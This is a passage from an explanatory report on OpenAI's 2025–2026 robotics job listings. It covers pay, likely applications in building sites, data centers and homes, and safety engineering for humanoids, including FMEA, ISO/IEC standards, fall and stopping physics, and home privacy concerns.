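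| Program manager, actuators | $207,000–$285,000 | 24 October |
| Motor design and prototyping engineer | $225,000–$318,000 | 26 October |

Cross found that base pay for all the robotics jobs in September ranged from $177,000 to $500,000. The actuator designer's pay, up to $445,000, weakens Cross's argument that the top salary, for a data engineer, shows where OpenAI's main problem lies. It is about a tenth below that top salary and higher than the pay for many machine learning jobs elsewhere. OpenAI evidently considers a good actuator designer nearly as hard to find as a good data engineer.

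OpenAI advertised the senior design job first and the more specialized jobs in testing and prototyping afterward, as one would expect if the designer was to shape the rest of the group. The lower pay ranges later in the year therefore don't mean that OpenAI was economizing.

### What job advertisements can prove

A job advertisement is fairly reliable evidence of what a company wants to be able to do. Advertisements are easy to write, but interviewing gear designers takes up engineers' time, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to fake an interest in motor windings. The listings are also consistent in a way that would be hard to invent. For example, backdrivability appears in both the designer's list of trade-offs and the test engineer's list of measurements.

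In August 2026 OpenAI was looking for a mechanical engineer for sensing and a gear designer, roles that require much the same skills as the January 2025 listings that The Decoder described. The advertisements do not show whether OpenAI had filled the earlier jobs and wanted more people of the same kind, or had spent 19 months failing to find the right people.

Vacancies are also a poor guide to a team's make-up, because a team advertises for the people it lacks. A group of fifty researchers and five mechanical engineers that decided to build a robot would advertise mostly for mechanical engineers. The August list, with ten hardware jobs out of 22, could have come from a group like that or from one made up mainly of hardware engineers. Researchers are especially likely to be missing from job listings, because laboratories often recruit them through personal contacts or move them from other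 projects, as OpenAI did when it turned the Sora team toward world simulation for robots. The absence of research scientists from the list is therefore very weak evidence about how much research was going on.

In May, the actuator designer's job was in OpenAI's Research department. The October listings included paragraphs about "our Robotics team", with no indication that it had only weeks left. Shao reported that the hardware staff moved to Applied in a November reorganization. 宋 noticed that robotics jobs paying up to $485,000 were still on the careers page after the team was gone.

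42号电波 draws the boldest conclusion from the listings, taking those for a gear designer, a supply chain manager and a commercial lawyer as evidence that the project is moving from the laboratory to a product. The claim that it is leaving the laboratory is convincing, since OpenAI plainly wants its own hardware. But hiring a lawyer need not point to a product, because a company needs one to sign contracts with suppliers and data-collection firms long before it has a customer.

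Tesla's experience suggests that hiring can signal a serious attempt to build a humanoid without showing when customers will receive one. Elon Musk presented the Optimus humanoid in August 2021 at an event whose stated purpose was to recruit engineers. Tesla already had factories and years of experience with electric motors, batteries and suppliers. Even so, production began roughly five years after the announcement, and according to humanoid.guide, Tesla had still not shipped a robot to a customer by the time Altman confirmed OpenAI's plans. Musk blamed the difficulty on parts and a supply chain that were largely new. At the same pace, counting from Altman's call for engineers, OpenAI would start production in 2031.

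A demonstration can come much sooner. Tesla had a prototype walking on stage 13 months after announcing its robot, but most of that prototype's actuators were bought. A second prototype, with actuators Tesla had designed itself, could not yet walk. OpenAI could also demonstrate a robot that runs mostly on bought actuators in 2027, and it may have to rely on them to meet that date. An engineer who answered October's advertisement for motor design would be unlikely to start before the end of 2026, which leaves at most a year to design, wind, test and redesign the motors for a whole body.

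## What the robots are meant to do, and how they are to be made safe

In its advertisement for a firmware engineer, still online in late November 2026, OpenAI says it wants robots in the near term "to support skilled workers to build our future infrastructure." In the long term, the company imagines "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need." Both uses would put robots close to people, but existing robot safety rules mostly assume that robots work away from people.

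### Building sites first, homes later

Altman continued to put industry before homes throughout 2026. After his recruiting post in May, eWeek concluded that the immediate work had more to do with job sites than with homes. According to humanoid.guide, he said on the Sources podcast that industrial infrastructure and manufacturing would come before homes. גינזבורג also puts factories and data centers first and mentions private homes only as a later possibility. OpenAI has not named the first application.

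On an episode of Stripe cofounder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, released on 29 October, Altman described AI controlling robots that run chip factories, build turbines or solar panels, and build data centers, which would then run more AI (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He called these "self-replicating data centers" and said they were "within grasp".

Collison asked whether permits and parts were holding up data centers more than labor was. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, and that this would solve the shortage "over a long period of time". Unlike helping an electrician on a building site, this work would put robots into factories that mostly belong to other companies, and chip plants already move their wafers automatically on overhead rails. It also would not speed up permits. Altman told Collison that memory makers build cautiously because they remember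 almost going bankrupt from having too many factories. Robots might make a new factory cheaper, but its owner would still have to worry about finding buyers for its chips.

### The physical work in a data center

OpenAI has not listed the tasks it has in mind, but construction and operation make very different demands on a robot. On a building site, it might carry pipes over rubble and up stairs, in dust and rain. A finished server hall has flat floors and straight aisles, and much of the work is moving heavy equipment and plugging in small connectors. A full rack of AI servers can weigh more than a metric ton. The pin inside a common type of fiber-optic plug is 1.25 millimeters across, and a speck of dust on its tip can spoil the connection.

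Lifting shows why legs are a handicap here. Suppose a 60-kilogram humanoid stands upright and holds a 30-kilogram server 40 centimeters in front of its ankles. The combined center of mass moves forward by

30 × 0.40 / (60 + 30) = 0.13 m

If the foot extends 15 centimeters in front of the ankle, the robot is two centimeters from tipping over, so it has to lean back. The server also puts about 118 newton-meters of torque on the shoulders, or 59 on each, more than twice what the example elbow with 25:1 gears could produce. A wheeled machine with a lifting platform and a heavy battery near the floor avoids both problems.

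A humanoid is hard to justify in a finished data center, and Altman has named data centers as a place where OpenAI would use a different shape. A humanoid makes more sense on a building site with stairs and uneven ground, although tracked or four-legged machines can handle some of that too. The human shape is best suited to personal robots, which is the use OpenAI expects last.

Having robots "support" workers also makes the engineering harder. A locked door can keep people safe from a robot that works alone at night, but a robot that passes tools to an electrician has to move within reach of the electrician's hands and face.

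### The industrial designer and the safety engineer

Two of the job advertisements concern the robot as a product. In June, OpenAI advertised for a *Lead Industrial Designer, Robotics* to decide what the robots should look like, offering $207,000 to $310,000. It wants "production-intent" geometry, meaning computer models of the outer surfaces exact enough to go straight into the engineers' design files. Designers often hand over sketches and renderings instead, which engineers then have to turn into buildable parts. OpenAI also favors experience with Class A surfaces, a term from car design for visible surfaces so smooth that reflections run across the joins without a kink.

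The designer would also create "a cohesive design language across robotic platforms", such as shared proportions, materials and details. A company with one robot would not need this, so the phrase supports Altman's statement that OpenAI will make several form factors. The job listing is weaker evidence that a product is near, because "production-intent" describes the quality of the drawings and OpenAI also wants someone who can start from "ambiguous product concepts".

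Looks have some bearing on safety, because people judge what a machine can do partly by its shape. A robot with five-fingered hands may lead someone to trust it with a pan of hot oil before it can carry one. The covering matters more directly. OpenAI's *Mechanical Engineer, Soft Goods Design* is for an engineer who would take flexible and compliant parts into production, and padding is one likely use. If a moving arm has an effective mass *m* and speed *v*, and comes to rest over a distance *d*, the average force is

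*F* = *mv*² / 2*d*

Stopping a three-kilogram mass moving at one meter per second takes an average force of 750 newtons if hard plastic and skin compress by 2 millimeters. Soft padding that extends the stopping distance to 20 millimeters reduces the force to 75 newtons.

The safety job pays far more than the design job. OpenAI offers its *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics* $381,000 to $423,000 to define the safety strategy from early development through deployment. The opening was on the August list and still there in late October. OpenAI wanted the recruit to "help build and scale" the safety function, which suggests it was at an early stage, though other people may already have been working on it.

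Much of the job is to work out in advance how the robot could hurt someone. One method OpenAI names is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers go through the machine part by part. Take the sensor that measures the wrist's angle. If it sticks, the controller calculates that the wrist has not moved, pushes harder and may drive a tool into somebody's hand. In a common version of the method, the team rates severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

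8 × 4 × 7 = 224

A second sensor lets the controller detect when the two readings differ. If that lowers the detection score from 7 to 2, the product of the scores falls to 64. The scores are rough judgments, but they help a team decide which faults to fix first.

The engineer would then assemble a safety case, a written argument that the robot is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. OpenAI also wants plans for gathering evidence for "future certification activities", so the robot had evidently not yet been certified. The engineer would represent the company before standards bodies and regulators, which would give OpenAI a chance to influence draft rules.

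### What the existing standards cover

OpenAI prefers candidates who know several international standards, including ISO 10218, ISO 13849 and IEC 61508. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and the IEC is its counterpart for electrical technology. Regulators, insurers and customers often rely on their standards, though the standards are not themselves laws.

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2024), covers the robot itself, and the second covers its installation in a workplace. The installer knows the task, the tools and where people will stand, and can choose fences, light barriers or speed limits to match.

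ISO 13849 covers the parts of a machine's control system that keep people safe, such as the chain from an emergency-stop button through a relay to the motors. It grades them by performance level, from a to e. At level d, which the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required for most of a robot's safety functions, a dangerous failure may occur at most about once in a million hours. IEC 61508 applies more broadly, to safety-related electronics and software in many industries, and has its own scale of four safety integrity levels.

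Engineers can use records of other relays to estimate how often a relay will fail. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards instead require strict methods for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing it. A reviewer can trace a requirement such as "stop if the door opens" to the lines of code that carry it out.

A learned policy does not fit either approach. It is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted together, and no line in it deals with doors or people. Its safety is also hard to establish by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a policy causes fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, a company would need to run it for about three million hours without any. That would take a hundred robots running nonstop nearly three and a half years. Retraining the policy changes its behavior, so strictly speaking the count would start again.

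Engineers usually get around this by leaving the policy out of the safety system. The policy proposes a movement, and a separate, much simpler controller blocks it if it breaks a fixed limit. One such limit is the distance to the nearest person. If a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 meters a second, the robot moves at speed *v*, its sensors take *t*₁ seconds to react and it then brakes evenly for *t*₂ seconds, they need to be at least this far apart when the sensors first register the person:

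*S* = 1.6 (*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v* *t*₁ + *v* *t*₂ / 2

For a robot moving at one meter a second, with *t*₁ = 0.1 and *t*₂ = 0.4, the minimum distance from a person is 1.1 meters. The calculation does not depend on what the policy has learned. But a robot that hands tools to people has to come closer, so its controller must permit contact and limit speed and force instead.

A distance limit also doesn't prevent harm that involves no collision. A household robot could put a plastic bowl on a hot stove, or leave a knife where a child can reach it, while moving slowly and touching nobody. Only the learned part of the system can recognize what the robot is handling and how it could cause harm.

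### Why a walking robot is hard to stop

The usual last resort for stopping a robot arm is to cut its power. Brakes then clamp the joints, and the arm stays in place because its base is bolted to the floor. But a humanoid that loses power in the middle of a step may fall over.

The fall can be worse than the movement that someone wanted to stop. Treat the robot as a stiff, uniform rod 1.7 meters tall with a mass of 60 kilograms. When it hits the ground, the top is moving at

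√(3*gL*) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s

or about 25 kilometers an hour, and the fall releases around 500 joules. A lean of two degrees grows to 30 degrees in a little over a second. A real robot would bend or crumple, so the figures are only a guide, but nobody would want to kneel beside it with a screwdriver.

A balancing robot therefore needs another safe state. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes one solution from the American manufacturer Agility Robotics. Its latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes around the corner, which leaves it less far to fall.

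The weakness of kneeling is that the motors have to keep working until the robot is down. A dead battery or a crashed program could leave it unable to reach its safe state. OpenAI's firmware job overlaps with the safety job here, because the firmware engineer would design fault detection, backup systems and "safe-state behavior". One of the tools is a watchdog, a timer that the main program has to reset every few milliseconds. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and a separate circuit takes over. That circuit can simply cut the power in a fixed arm, but in a humanoid it might have to lower 60 kilograms to the floor without the main computer. OpenAI also wants the engineer to inject failures deliberately during testing, which is a sensible way to check that the backup works.

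Speed limits can conflict with balance too. If a hard shove sets the robot's body moving at speed *v*, with its center of mass at height *h*, a simple model of walking puts the spot where it must place its foot to stop at a distance

*x* = *v* √(*h* / *g*)

ahead of its center of mass. For one meter a second and a height of 0.9 meters, that is 30 centimeters. If the robot has 0.4 seconds to take the step, the foot has to average at least 0.75 meters a second. A safety controller that held the feet to half a meter a second would make the robot fall.

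### The standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, published the case for it in 2025, while a British committee was accepting comments, due by 12 April. Companies were already using balancing robots in their facilities, but no ISO safety standard covered them. ISO 10218 did not cover the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excluded robots that balance, and ISO 13482, for service robots, did not apply in industry.

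A working draft followed, and the entry for ISO's *Robotics — Part 1* dates the end of that stage to 21 June 2025. The German standards institute DIN says work on a European version began on 9 January 2026. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the ISO project had reached the committee draft by June 2026. The national members of ISO's robotics committee review that draft. A public enquiry draft normally comes next, then usually a final draft and publication. ISO projects often take about three years from the proposal, so OpenAI may well hold its 2027 demonstration before the standard is published.

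The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power." It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. These include data centers and should include fenced building sites, but not homes. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely controlled by an operator, which would rule out a humanoid that a person steers remotely all the time. A planned second part will cover installation for particular uses.

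A wheeled robot that stays upright without power would come under a separate ISO working draft for industrial mobile robots, which excludes balancing ones. OpenAI could probably make a safety case for the wheeled robot more easily, since it can still stop by cutting the power to its wheels. That is another reason to expect something other than a humanoid in OpenAI's data centers.

ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for robots in homes. ISO's *Robotics*, a 2024 draft revision, would replace the 2014 edition and cover both personal and commercial settings. A later draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots. In June 2026 it was at the final draft stage but still unpublished. If OpenAI sold a humanoid first to builders and later to households, it would have to assess the robot under a second standard, even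 with the same hardware.

China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). The article is an interview with E Lei, whose organization led the drafting of the part on motion control. The standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 meters a second near people. A 60-kilogram robot walking at that speed has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, less than a sixtieth of what the stiff rod releases when it falls, so the limit reduces the danger of a robot bumping into someone far more than the danger of it falling on them.

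Most of the figures that 北京日报 gives concern ability. A robot should update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second, and it should succeed at least 90% of the time when picking up rigid objects with one arm, or 85% for soft or fragile ones. E Lei calls these figures minimums, but a household robot that failed with 15 glasses in every hundred would still meet them. A new international standard has a similar emphasis. It tests legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026), but a robot that climbs stairs very well could still be unsafe for people standing below it.

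### Safety and privacy at home

Several companies do not plan to wait for the standards. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to begin working outside safety cages within 18 months and lists large advance orders for Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X. He cites no standard that is ready for them. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which prepares AI training data, told him that homes are especially difficult because children and pets move unpredictably, the light changes, and clutter partly hides objects.

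Cass thinks a robot maker must record every unexpected situation and failure, train its model on them and send the improved model back to the robots. Driverless car companies spent billions of dollars and more than a decade building systems to do this, and he puts humanoids about ten years behind them. His company sells services for this work, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But he is right that a polished demonstration shows little about how a robot handles rare situations, and that a robot which has to avoid a collision at the last moment has usually made a mistake earlier.

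His remedy creates a privacy problem. To learn from every failure at home, a company needs recordings from inside the home, and these will show children, papers on tables, and visitors who never agreed to be recorded. 1X's plan to let employees steer NEO remotely goes further, because it lets a stranger look around the house and move things. Running the robot on a model as large as GPT-6 Astra would add to the problem, since the robot would have to send its camera images to a data center. A smaller model on the robot could keep more of the images at home, though it would probably be less capable.

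A hacker who broke into such a robot would gain control of its cameras and arms. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most were about physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions. It also found that data protection affects how safe people feel around a robot.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety or privacy policy for its robots. It may not have had one, because in late October it was still looking for someone to define the safety strategy. It has also advertised for a device safety specialist to set up procedures for product-safety incidents and "privacy-sensitive issues", apparently for its consumer devices. A household robot would need similar procedures, as well as rules on who may watch through its cameras, how long OpenAI keeps the recordings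 and whether an owner can refuse to let the company train on them.
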